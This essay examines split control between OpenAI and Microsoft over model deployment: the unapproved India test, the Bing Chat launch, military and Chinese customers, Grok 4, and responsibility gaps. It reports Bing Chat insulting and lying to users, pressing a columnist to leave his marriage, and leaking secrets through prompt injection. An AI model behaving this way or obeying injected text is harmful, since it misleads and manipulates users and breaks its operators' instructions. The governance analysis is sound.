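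The trial did not settle any of the open questions about the test, including whether Microsoft had needed the DSB's approval in India and who had gone ahead without it. The jury's verdict concerned other claims, including Musk's accusation that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned the organisation into a moneymaking business behind his back (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that this broke a charitable trust created by Musk's $38 million in donations. Molo also argued that OpenAI's leaders had failed to put safety first, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported.

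The India test and the later argument about GPT-4 Turbo have little in common except that both involved the board, but some coverage of the trial conflated them.

| | India test | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022, before GPT-4's public launch | 2023, after GPT-4's public launch |
| Company releasing the model | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Complaint | Microsoft gave the model to the public before the board approved it | Altman told Mira Murati that lawyers had cleared the model to skip the board |
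| Best evidence | Microsoft's own admission | Murati's sworn account of the conversation |
| Main uncertainty | Who at Microsoft authorised the test | Whether the board reviewed the model, and whether it had to |

Microsoft ran the India test, and the complaint about Altman is that he did not tell the directors about it. Hagey's account lists the test separately from the three GPT-4 enhancements that Altman discussed with the directors that winter. Confusing the test with those enhancements makes it look like Altman's decision.

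### Whether a public test is a deployment

Microsoft could have argued that it did not need the DSB's approval because a test is not a deployment. Engineers do treat the two differently. They launch a product when they believe it is ready, and they run a test to find out whether it is. A test goes to a limited group and ends on a set date or as soon as something goes wrong.

People reading the model's answers are no safer in a test than after a launch. Approval is meant to protect people from an unsafe model, so it makes sense to require it as soon as people outside the companies can use the model.

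Medicine has a good solution to the same problem. Researchers need approval before they give an untested drug to the first volunteer, even though the purpose of the trial is to find out whether the drug is safe. The manufacturer needs a further approval to sell it. The first approval is narrower, covering only a small number of people, who know they are in a trial. A short DSB approval for trials could have worked the same way.

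Microsoft's description of the DSB also suggests that the test needed approval, because the public had not used GPT-4 before. But Microsoft published that description a year after the test, and the rules staff followed in 2022 may have been vaguer.

Microsoft's denial that it had used GPT-4 also suggests that it did not think tests were exempt. If the company had thought that the board had no say over tests, it could have given that simpler answer, even after the reversal, but it does not seem to have done so. The most reasonable conclusion is that the test was a deployment and that Microsoft should have waited.

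Cases are harder when people have agreed to take part. Paid testers have signed a contract. Someone who joins a waiting list for an experimental product has accepted some risk, though probably without knowing how much. People who open a search engine and find a chatbot in it have accepted the least risk.

### Which controls failed

The control action that Microsoft took without approval was starting the test. There are at least three plausible explanations:

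- The Bing team did not know that the model needed the board's approval, which no earlier model had clearly required.
- The team knew about the board but thought that a test did not count as a deployment.
- The team knew that it needed approval and went ahead anyway, perhaps because of a deadline.

Better training would have fixed only the first problem, and a clear definition of deployment would have fixed only the second. If the team knowingly broke the rule, the board would have needed a way to enforce it. Release software that blocked a launch until the board approved it would have helped in every case, as long as the Bing team could not switch off the block.

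Several kinds of feedback also failed. Users' complaints reached a Microsoft forum, but the representative who read them did not recognise the product. If Microsoft had told its support staff about the test and whom to contact, she could have forwarded Gupta's post the same day. Parakhin therefore misjudged how the chatbot was behaving. He believed that nobody was complaining, although people had been complaining on his own company's website for months.

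OpenAI could not see the conversations unless Microsoft shared them. If the model was GPT-4, OpenAI, as its developer, had the most to learn from a report that it became abusive in long conversations. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman for information about the test, and he had to get it from his staff or Microsoft.

Microsoft could have stopped the test at any time, because it ran the model on its own servers and controlled the Bing website. OpenAI could only ask Microsoft to stop. Threatening to delay the next model might have made the request more persuasive, but the threat would have been risky because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. The DSB could have refused its approval, which would have put Microsoft clearly in the wrong but would not have shut anything down. If OpenAI's directors had known about the test, they could have told Altman to object.

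There is no public evidence that anyone stopped the test early or that anyone at Microsoft faced consequences. Hilton's remark suggests that OpenAI did not do much either. The companies did put GPT-4 through the joint review at some point, and OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman a year later because they had lost trust in him, which the test may have contributed to. Neither step addressed how Microsoft had been able to start the test without the board.

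### The case for the test

The best defence of Microsoft is that companies have to try a chatbot on ordinary people, because they can't predict everything those people will type. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. After the new Bing told a reporter that it loved him, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

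Mehdi and Scott were defending the new Bing in general, but their argument applies at least as well to the Indian test. It is better to find a fault in a limited test than after a worldwide launch. Nobody has documented serious harm from the test, either. The published complaints are about insults and wrong answers, and Campbell, who had no reason to protect Microsoft, thought the model was not very dangerous.

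One reply is that the testers were members of the public who had come to use a search engine, and they bore the risk of an unapproved model so that Microsoft could improve a product for everyone else. NYU Stern's article criticises testing "in the wild" and favours keeping new systems in the laboratory until they are fully tested. That goes too far if Mehdi and Scott are right that some faults appear only in public use. Even then, Microsoft could have asked the DSB for approval before the live test.

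A more damaging reply is that the complaints did not prevent the same behaviour at launch. A live test is useful only if somebody reads the results. Microsoft said in February 2023 that insights from India had helped inform its work on the new Bing, but that month the new Bing insulted users much as Sydney had insulted Gupta. Gupta had described the problem eleven weeks before the launch, but Microsoft limited conversations to five turns only after the launch had gone wrong.

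Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Parakhin's remark about zero negative feedback makes ignorance more likely. More charitably, if the complaints concerned an older model, Microsoft's engineers may have thought that the newer GPT-4 had solved the problem.

The absence of documented harm is only moderately reassuring because the complaints were easy to miss. If, to use invented figures, one conversation in 2,000 turned hostile and one affected user in 100 posted about it on the forum, Microsoft would have received one post for every 200,000 conversations. A few posts could have come from hundreds of bad conversations, and a user who followed dangerous advice might never have connected the result with Bing.

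The DSB might well have approved the test if Microsoft had asked. Its thresholds depended on a model's capabilities, and a chatbot that gives angry replies is not an obvious threat to public safety. In that case, asking would have briefly delayed Microsoft, and OpenAI would have known that the test was running and could have requested the results.

### What remains unknown

Microsoft has not published how many people used GPT-4 in the test. The risk was small if only a few hundred did, but "test" would be a misleading word if there were hundreds of thousands. The test's location is also uncertain. Schmidt mentioned Indonesia, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* repeated this, but Microsoft's admission, as Warren and Trahan describe it, covered only India.

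The exact version of the model matters even more. OpenAI spent months after August 2022 testing GPT-4 and training it to refuse harmful requests. An early version might have had only part of that training, and so could have given a determined user help that the finished GPT-4 would refuse. The forum posts don't show whether it would have done so, because nobody in the published exchanges asked for help with anything dangerous.

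The posts give only a weak clue about which model Gupta and the others used. Agrawal became Twitter's chief executive in November 2021, so a chatbot that named him must have had information from that month or later. A model from 2020 could not have learned this in training, but it could have found Agrawal's name in Bing's search results, so this does not show that the chatbot was GPT-4. The chatbot behaved similarly to the new Bing in February, which suggests that it was GPT-4, but Microsoft's reference to "earlier models" suggests that it was not.

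Nobody has publicly named the person who authorised the test. It could have been an engineer who treated it as a routine experiment, or a senior executive who knew about the DSB and decided not to wait. An engineer's mistake would suggest that Microsoft had explained the rule badly, while an executive's decision would suggest that the company did not feel bound by it.

It is also unclear what Microsoft told the users. Madhyamam reported that they did not know they were using GPT-4, which is plausible, since OpenAI had not yet announced the model. The people on the forum clearly knew they were talking to a chatbot. They may have seen a notice that the feature was experimental, but even a careful notice would have left out an important fact if it did not mention that the board set up to approve the model had not yet done so.

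## When the two companies disagree

There is no good evidence that OpenAI objected to the India test before it began. In several later disputes one company clearly wanted something that the other did not, and the result depended largely on which of four powers each company had:

- *Advising.* A company can give its opinion before the other decides, and the other can ignore it.
- *Being notified.* The other company has to tell it about a decision, preferably early enough for it to object or prepare.
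- *Vetoing.* The other company cannot begin a release without its agreement.
- *Stopping.* A company can end a release that has already begun, without the other's help.

A company can have some of these powers and lack the rest. Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before it tested ChatGPT on the public in 2022. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into Bing at the time, and its executives had concerns about the launch. They could give advice, but ChatGPT's model was apparently below the DSB's threshold, so Microsoft had no vote. Microsoft could have stopped ChatGPT by cutting off the servers, but that would have been a drastic step against a company it had invested in.

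A formal veto may also be unenforceable, since Microsoft can launch any model whose weights it already has. OpenAI's most reliable veto is to withhold a model it has not yet delivered.

### OpenAI's warning about Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 itself. That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go more slowly, warning "about the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more" (quoted by HKCERT, a Hong Kong cybersecurity centre). OpenAI mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Roach in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

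Bing Chat insulted people, lied, sulked and claimed to have identified its enemies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* reports that it also tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. Some users extracted company secrets through prompt injection, feeding the chatbot text that made it act against its instructions.

Microsoft responded within weeks by limiting conversations to five turns, and announced a higher limit by the end of the month. Dixit wrote in June that Microsoft had needed several months of work before the chatbot could hold long conversations without an outburst, and that it still often gave wrong answers.

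The evidence for the warning is reasonable but narrow, because the Journal relied on people familiar with the matter and the other outlets only repeat its report. OpenAI also deserves only limited credit for foresight, since a new chatbot in early 2023 was almost certain to be inaccurate or bizarre at times. The more useful part of the warning was the advice to train the model further before putting it into a search engine.

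OpenAI may have had the power to block Bing Chat's launch, not just advise on it. GPT-4 was above the DSB's threshold, and Bing Chat was the model's first wide release, so the board should have had to approve the launch. The companies have not published the date of the board's decision. If the board did approve, and if each company had a veto on it, OpenAI's representatives agreed to a launch that others at OpenAI thought was premature. The representatives may have considered rudeness and factual errors too minor for a board concerned with dangerous capabilities.

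OpenAI also had a strong reason not to block the launch. Less than a month earlier, Microsoft had extended its partnership with OpenAI, reportedly with an investment of about $10 billion. A veto would have delayed a product that OpenAI's main investor badly wanted to release. A company in that position might well only give advice, even if the rules allowed it to veto the release.

### Which faults were in the model and which in the product

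Microsoft says it first tested the model with OpenAI by attacking it, and that a multidisciplinary team then ran many rounds of attacks on Bing Chat itself before the limited preview. Other testers behaved like ordinary users to find out what could go wrong without deliberate misuse.

Microsoft also measured how often the chatbot gave harmful answers, how often jailbreaks worked, and how often its answers were "ungrounded". An ungrounded answer makes a claim that the source material does not support, even if the claim is true.

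This was a serious programme, but Microsoft described it in October 2023, eight months after the launch. It listed the limit on exchanges as one of the ways it managed risk, but did not mention that the five-turn limit came only after the chatbot had misbehaved in public. Other measures may also have come late.

Testing the model and the product separately makes sense because either can cause faults, and the two companies have different ways to fix them. The table is an interpretation, since neither company has published a full diagnosis.

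| Fault | Probable part of the model | Probable part of the product | Quickest repair | More lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility in long conversations | Too little training to stay calm | No tight limit on length | Microsoft shortens sessions | Further training |
| Wrong answers about search results | A tendency to invent facts | Poor pages from the search engine, presented with its authority | Microsoft adds source links | Further training and better search |
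| Secrets revealed by prompt injection | Difficulty telling instructions from other text | Confidential material where the model could read it | Microsoft removes the material | Training the model to resist |

Microsoft could make the hostility much rarer by shortening conversations, without changing the model's weights, so the product clearly contributed. But shorter conversations only give the model less opportunity to turn hostile. A different product that allowed long sessions could have had the same problem, and the hostile chatbot in the India test was probably an earlier example if it ran on GPT-4.

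A clean experiment would put the same weights behind a different interface, or a different model into Bing, but nobody seems to have published one. OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT that March, but it had probably trained that version further, so a comparison with Bing would mix the effects of the extra training and the different interface.

Microsoft's staff could not always easily investigate the model either. According to Roach, the Journal reported that some of them complained of restricted access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft held the weights as a company, but an engineer looking into a strange transcript might still have had to ask OpenAI what caused it.

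OpenAI was therefore right to recommend more training, and Microsoft was right that it could do something useful without waiting for it. Microsoft made a serious mistake by limiting the length of conversations only after the launch. A five-turn limit in the first week would have annoyed some users, but it would probably have prevented most of the alarming conversations.

### Military users and OpenAI's ban

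The two companies also disagreed about who should be allowed to use the models and for what. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI then removed the reference to military use and kept a narrower rule against harming people or developing weapons.

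While the ban was still in force, Microsoft was offering the models to the US military. In an October 2023 presentation at a Defense Department training seminar in Los Angeles, a Microsoft employee suggested, among other things, using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to produce pictures for training battle management systems. These programs give commanders an overview of a battle and help them coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements.

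According to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Microsoft said that the battlefield use of DALL-E was only a potential use and that work on it had not begun. Microsoft also said that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft.

OpenAI said that it had played no part in the presentation and had no evidence of anyone using its models in this way. That was probably true, but OpenAI does not see what customers type on Azure, so it would have had no such evidence even if the military had been using DALL-E every day.

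The Pentagon probably used the models in some form. Wired reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises the story and Microsoft's response. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's terms. It did not say when the Pentagon gained access, but noted that the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025.

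It is harder to establish that anyone broke OpenAI's rule, even in spirit. The rule banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and much military work carries no such risk. A promotional page from Microsoft suggests that armed forces use Azure OpenAI to answer staff questions about leave, pay and careers, which is not warfare in any ordinary sense. Generating training images for a battle management system is much closer to what the rule seems meant to prevent, but there is no evidence that this went ahead.

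OpenAI had none of the four powers over these customers, as far as the public record shows. It was apparently not told about the presentation, and it had no agreement with the Pentagon that it could refuse to sign or threaten to end.

By 2026 OpenAI was dealing with the military directly. In February it agreed to supply models for classified work after the Defense Department accepted limits that included a ban on domestic mass surveillance, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). At the end of August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the tools approved for unclassified work, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

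OpenAI argued that its Pentagon agreement was safer than relying on a usage policy. It would control how it deployed the models, have strong contract terms, and send its own security-cleared staff to work with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI lacked these safeguards on Azure in 2023, when it had a clear rule but no means of applying it to Microsoft's customers.

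Direct control does not guarantee strict rules, though. The Intercept (2026) found contract language describing "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". Defense Department spokesman Jacob Bliss replied that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's limits on surveillance and weapons bind a military customer that gets the same models from Microsoft.

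### Customers in China

The disagreement over China is better documented and has lasted longer. OpenAI has never officially offered its services in mainland China, but developers there could often reach its API anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would block this traffic, and it did so from 9 July.

Microsoft kept its own service open. It told reporters that eligible customers in China could still use Azure OpenAI through models in other regions, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. In a statement to the South China Morning Post, Microsoft's Hong Kong office gave a similar answer about customers there and added, "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions." Liu and Osawa's *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* reported that three customers of Azure's Chinese joint venture confirmed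 they had access to the models.

Microsoft also recruited the customers OpenAI was turning away. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of the block, Microsoft's official account on the messaging service WeChat published instructions for moving from OpenAI to Azure. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* attributes the difference to the companies' incentives. Microsoft had sales targets to meet in every region, while OpenAI had no such quota and could more easily give up a market for the sake of security.

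Chinese customers still had to follow Microsoft's rules, which were easier to meet and perhaps to break. A company could apply with its details or a work email address. Some customers said they had used the models without difficulty, even to help train their own models. Microsoft said such training violated its terms.

Later in 2024 Microsoft closed the service to individuals in mainland China but kept it open to businesses. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* describes an email in which Microsoft attributed the change to "local regulatory requirements". Microsoft had kept serving these individuals despite OpenAI's policy, and apparently removed them because of Chinese regulation.

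By June 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026). Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant buyers of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to sell to companies in China because they feared harmful use and theft of their intellectual property.

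One form of that theft is distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. It can look like ordinary heavy use because each request may be harmless. Entarabi, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI privately urged Microsoft to do more to prevent distillation. Microsoft replied that it monitors use automatically and sells only to established companies. But Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese buyers faced no additional scrutiny and that it was difficult to track how a model's answers were used.

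In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend roughly another $500 million. The talks angered OpenAI, which had been complaining to Microsoft for months about distillation by Chinese firms in general, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). The report did not accuse ByteDance itself of distillation, and Microsoft believed ByteDance used the models mainly for work such as software development, according to 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

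OpenAI can therefore advise and complain, but it seems unable to veto or suspend a customer. It also lacks the evidence its complaints depend on, because Microsoft does the abuse monitoring on Azure. OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft for signs of distillation there or infer them from the behaviour of a rival's model.

Microsoft's position is defensible because it has the right to resell the models, and a business that buys them on Azure at least comes under Microsoft's monitoring, which it would not if it used a stolen account. OpenAI has also supplied Chinese companies. In July 2026 it confirmed supplying the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Those sales did not break US law, but they suggest that OpenAI's rule was partly about where a customer was located, and that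 the two companies differed less than their public positions implied.

A dispute between the companies may also draw in lawmakers. The day after the report about ByteDance, CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) reported that members of Congress had asked Microsoft for an explanation. The deal was still unfinished.

### Microsoft's caution over Grok 4

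The cloud partner can also be more careful than the developer. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI introduced Grok 4, a few days after its Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on X. Microsoft was preparing to offer the new model on Foundry, and the posts alarmed people inside Microsoft, according to The Verge's report *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*.

Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, but it delayed Grok 4 and spent July red teaming it. One of The Verge's sources described some of the early results as "very ugly". *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which draws on the same Verge story, reports that in August Microsoft decided on a private preview for selected customers instead of a full launch.

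The results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what was ugly about them or how Grok 4 compared with other models. The source may have seen only the worst reports. But Microsoft's behaviour supports the general account, since a company does not normally hold back a product it was about to sell unless something worries it.

Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reported. In its announcement, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI over the previous month to improve the model's "responsible design" and had tested its safety. Microsoft turned on its content filter by default and included it in the price. It also warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and told them to add their own checks and monitor the model's answers.

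The announcement is unusually cautious for product advertising. It does not explain whether xAI changed Grok 4's weights, Microsoft added protections around the model, or both. If the improvement came mainly from Microsoft's filter, people using Grok 4 through xAI would not have benefited from it.

Three other Grok models, including two faster versions of Grok 4, were already available on Foundry when Microsoft made the announcement. Microsoft may have tested those versions just as carefully and found fewer problems. Or the main model may have received more attention because the Hitler posts had made it notorious.

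Microsoft had strong powers over Grok 4, at least on its own platform, because it could refuse to launch the model or remove it later. Using these powers was fairly cheap because Azure customers already had OpenAI's models to choose from. A delay to Grok cost Microsoft some sales but did not leave a gap in its business. OpenAI was in a very different position before the launch of Bing Chat, because Microsoft was its main investor and supplied its computing power.

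### When the stricter standard applies

If both companies must agree to a release, the stricter one sets the standard, because it can refuse what the other would accept. If only one company has to agree, its standard applies, even when the other's is stricter. Split control can therefore make a deployment safer or less safe than the developer would have made it alone. The cases fit this pattern, but they also have a simpler explanation.

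| Case | Company with the stricter position | Its power over Microsoft's service | Whose standard applied there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Bing Chat, 2023 | OpenAI | Advice, and possibly an unused veto | Microsoft's |
| Military customers, 2023 | OpenAI | None that is publicly known | Microsoft's |
| Customers in China, since 2024 | OpenAI | Advice and complaints | Microsoft's |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Microsoft | Veto and power to stop | Microsoft's |

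Microsoft ran the service in all four cases in the table, and its standard applied each time, whether it was laxer than the developer's, as with OpenAI, or stricter, as with xAI. A simple explanation is that whoever runs the service decides. None of the cases shows a developer using a formal veto to stop a partner that wanted to go ahead, so they aren't evidence that such a veto would work.

Anthropic also refuses to sell in China, and Constantin reported that Microsoft offered Chinese customers OpenAI's models and others, but not Anthropic's. Microsoft has the same commercial reasons to sell both companies' models. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, runs its own models when Microsoft's customers buy them through Foundry, so it can turn a customer away without Microsoft's help. The contracts may differ in other ways too, but this comparison is better evidence for the value of a veto than anything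 in the table.

Four episodes are a small sample, and Microsoft is the cloud partner in all of them. Much of what is known about the Bing warning, the Pentagon's experiments and the Grok tests comes from unnamed sources. Public disputes are probably also unrepresentative, because people tend to talk to journalists when they have lost an argument. If OpenAI had quietly blocked several Microsoft releases through the DSB, outsiders might never have known. The episodes show that a cloud partner can be either the laxer or the stricter company, but not how often each happens.

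A policy's strictness is only a rough measure of its safety. OpenAI's old military ban might have stopped soldiers from using a harmless payroll assistant, and its China policy protects its commercial secrets as well as the public. Nobody has documented an injury that either rule would have prevented. Bing Chat's hostile conversations are the clearest harm in these cases that following the more cautious company's advice might have reduced.

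Even an effective veto protects only the people who use the service it covers. In August 2025, a business that could not get Grok 4 on Azure could still go to xAI, just as a Chinese business that OpenAI turned away could go to Microsoft. The stricter company can prevent this only if it has a veto over the other company's service as well as its own.

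## Whether anyone is responsible when control is split

If a GPT model on Microsoft's service gives somebody dangerous advice, Microsoft can point out that OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI can point out that Microsoft ran it. Philosophers call a harm a *responsibility gap* when it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. Some people use the term more loosely, for any harm that each party can blame on another. The looser use is misleading because two parties that blame each other may both be at fault.

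### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted into four in 1968. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, revise Hart's list for AI. For two companies that share control of a model, these four senses are the most useful:

- *Causing the harm.* The party did something, or failed to do something, that made a difference to whether the harm happened.
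- *Having the duty to prevent it.* The party's job, promise or legal position required it to act.
- *Deserving blame.* The party did wrong and has no good excuse.
- *Owing compensation.* The party has to pay the victim.

These often come apart in everyday life.

| Case | Who caused it | Who had the duty | Who deserves blame | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver has a heart attack without warning and hits a parked car | The driver | The driver | Nobody | The driver's insurer |
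| A lifeguard falls asleep and a swimmer drowns | The lifeguard, by failing to act | The lifeguard | The lifeguard | The lifeguard's employer |
| Lightning burns down an insured house | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The insurer |

A legislature can close a gap in compensation by making a company pay without proof of fault, but this does not settle who should have prevented the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that some companies can easily afford to pay and carry on as before, and that compensation rules do not cover risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm.

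They also count a duty to explain one's actions as a form of responsibility. A company can owe an explanation without deserving blame. After the test in India, for example, Microsoft owed the public an accurate account of which model it had used, even if the test had hurt nobody.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

The case for a gap in blame under split control goes like this:

1. A party deserves blame for a harm only if it had enough control over what led to the harm and knew enough to foresee it.
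2. Under split control, the developer and the cloud partner each lack some of the control and some of the knowledge.
3. Therefore neither had enough of both.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

Parts of this argument are decades old. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

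Thompson thought individual officials could still be responsible. He thought that blaming whoever was in charge, or the group as a whole, distorted responsibility, and he preferred to judge each official by what they had caused and whether they had acted willingly. Officials can answer the first test by arguing that the outcome would have been the same without them, and the second by arguing that they did not know what was going on. Staff at a cloud company could use both excuses. They could say that the model would have given the same answer on anybody's servers, and that the developer never warned them about it.

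In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the many hands problem to computing and described three further barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise. Developers can treat bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies can own a product while denying liability for what it does. Split control makes that denial easier, because one company can own the model while another owns the product.

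Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine that learns may behave in ways its maker and operator cannot predict, even in principle, and that it would then be unfair to hold them responsible for its behaviour. He thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

This problem would remain if OpenAI did everything itself. Splitting control adds a different one, because the company that reads the complaints may be able to predict a fault that the company able to retrain the model doesn't know about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn, and that AI has made these gaps worse by adding technical opacity. Two companies can reduce the organisational part of the problem by sharing what they know, but they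 may need better science to address the technical part.

### How much control is enough

The weakest step in the argument that neither company is responsible is the inference from "each company lacks some control" to "neither has enough". A driver does not control the weather, the brakes' design or other people's driving, but still has enough control to deserve blame for going through a red light. Microsoft could not retrain GPT-4 by itself as OpenAI could, but it had enough control over Bing Chat to shorten the conversations.

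Both companies can also be responsible for the same harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient a dangerous drug dose, and either company could have prevented this alone, OpenAI through training or Microsoft with a filter. If both failed, both failures caused the harm, because the patient would have been safe if either company had done its job. One company's carelessness does not excuse the other's.

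Responsibility is harder to assign when both companies have to act. Suppose OpenAI needs to supply a corrected model and Microsoft needs to install it, and neither does anything. A company has a good excuse only if it offered to do its part and the other company refused. It isn't enough that its own effort would have been useless without the other's. If two people stand beside a worker trapped under a beam that neither can lift alone, and neither moves, they can't both be excused by the other's inaction, because each could at least have asked for help.

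Philosophers disagree about blaming groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, critics ask how we can hold a whole group responsible for harm that only a few members caused without being unjust to the rest. This worry is less serious for two companies with a contract than for a crowd or a nation, since we can judge each company by its own part. But it still applies within each company, where most engineers had nothing to do with the decision. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose a form of shared responsibility to address similar gaps in responsibility in medicine.

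### When ignorance is no excuse

A company that arranged not to know about a fault can't use its ignorance as an excuse, just as a building manager who cancels fire inspections can't excuse a blocked exit by saying nobody reported it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could not have foreseen exactly what the system would do, but can deserve blame for deciding to use it. They would apply the same reasoning to a manager at a car company who puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads. They think applying it to the technology's developers is more controversial, since developers have less say in management's decisions.

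OpenAI agreed to a service on Azure whose conversations it could not read, so it knew in advance that it would not see what happened there. If abuse then went unnoticed for months, the missing logs would not be a sufficient excuse. OpenAI would also have to explain why it had accepted the arrangement and what else it had done to learn about serious problems.

A developer might have a good reason to give up some feedback. Hospitals do not want its staff reading patients' records, and those records should be protected. The companies could still arrange for Microsoft to report the type of fault without the patient's words. A small developer that had to accept a cloud company's standard terms deserves less blame for not knowing about faults than one that negotiated a contract worth billions.

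The ignorance must also have contributed to the harm. If OpenAI could not have recognised a particular fault even with full access to the logs, giving them up made no difference in that case.

### Philosophers who reject the gap

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame for a particular accident but deny that this is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. We accept this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person involved, and failed as rarely as the technology allowed.

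Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that people disagree about what counts as "reasonable precautions". Engineers have long experience with bridges but much less with chatbots. Letting the engineers set the standard would also be risky, because they might sincerely conclude that they had done everything anyone could expect of them.

The reply is persuasive, but the argument that split control creates a responsibility gap still fails. Once we know what precautions were reasonable, we can ask whether each company took them. A company that did not may deserve blame. If both did, the accident resembles the collapse of a well-built bridge.

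Others deny that the gap exists. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) questions whether "responsibility" is a good tool for this subject at all, and argues that there seems to be a gap because people use the word instead of looking closely at a complicated moral situation. One could also argue that AI produces too much responsibility, because several parties can be fully answerable for the same harm. The practical difficulty would then be deciding whom to pursue. This fits the drug dose example well, since both companies had failed.

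### How supply chains hide responsibility

The best support for the knowledge premise comes from law and computer science. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) studies products that several organisations build and run together, each controlling its own part. The paper uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the rest of the supply chain. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that.

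This makes risk assessment difficult. An assessor needs to know how the model was trained, which the developer knows, and what people are using it for, which the customer knows. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both. A bank's assistant on Azure involves three organisations even before the bank connects any other software.

A provider may be partly responsible for how little it knows about the use of its product. Large providers write terms of service that let them change or withdraw a product as they please while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when people use it. Most customers have to accept these terms because they depend on the provider much more than it depends on any one of them. If a provider helped to create its own ignorance in this way, it has a poor case for using that ignorance as an excuse.

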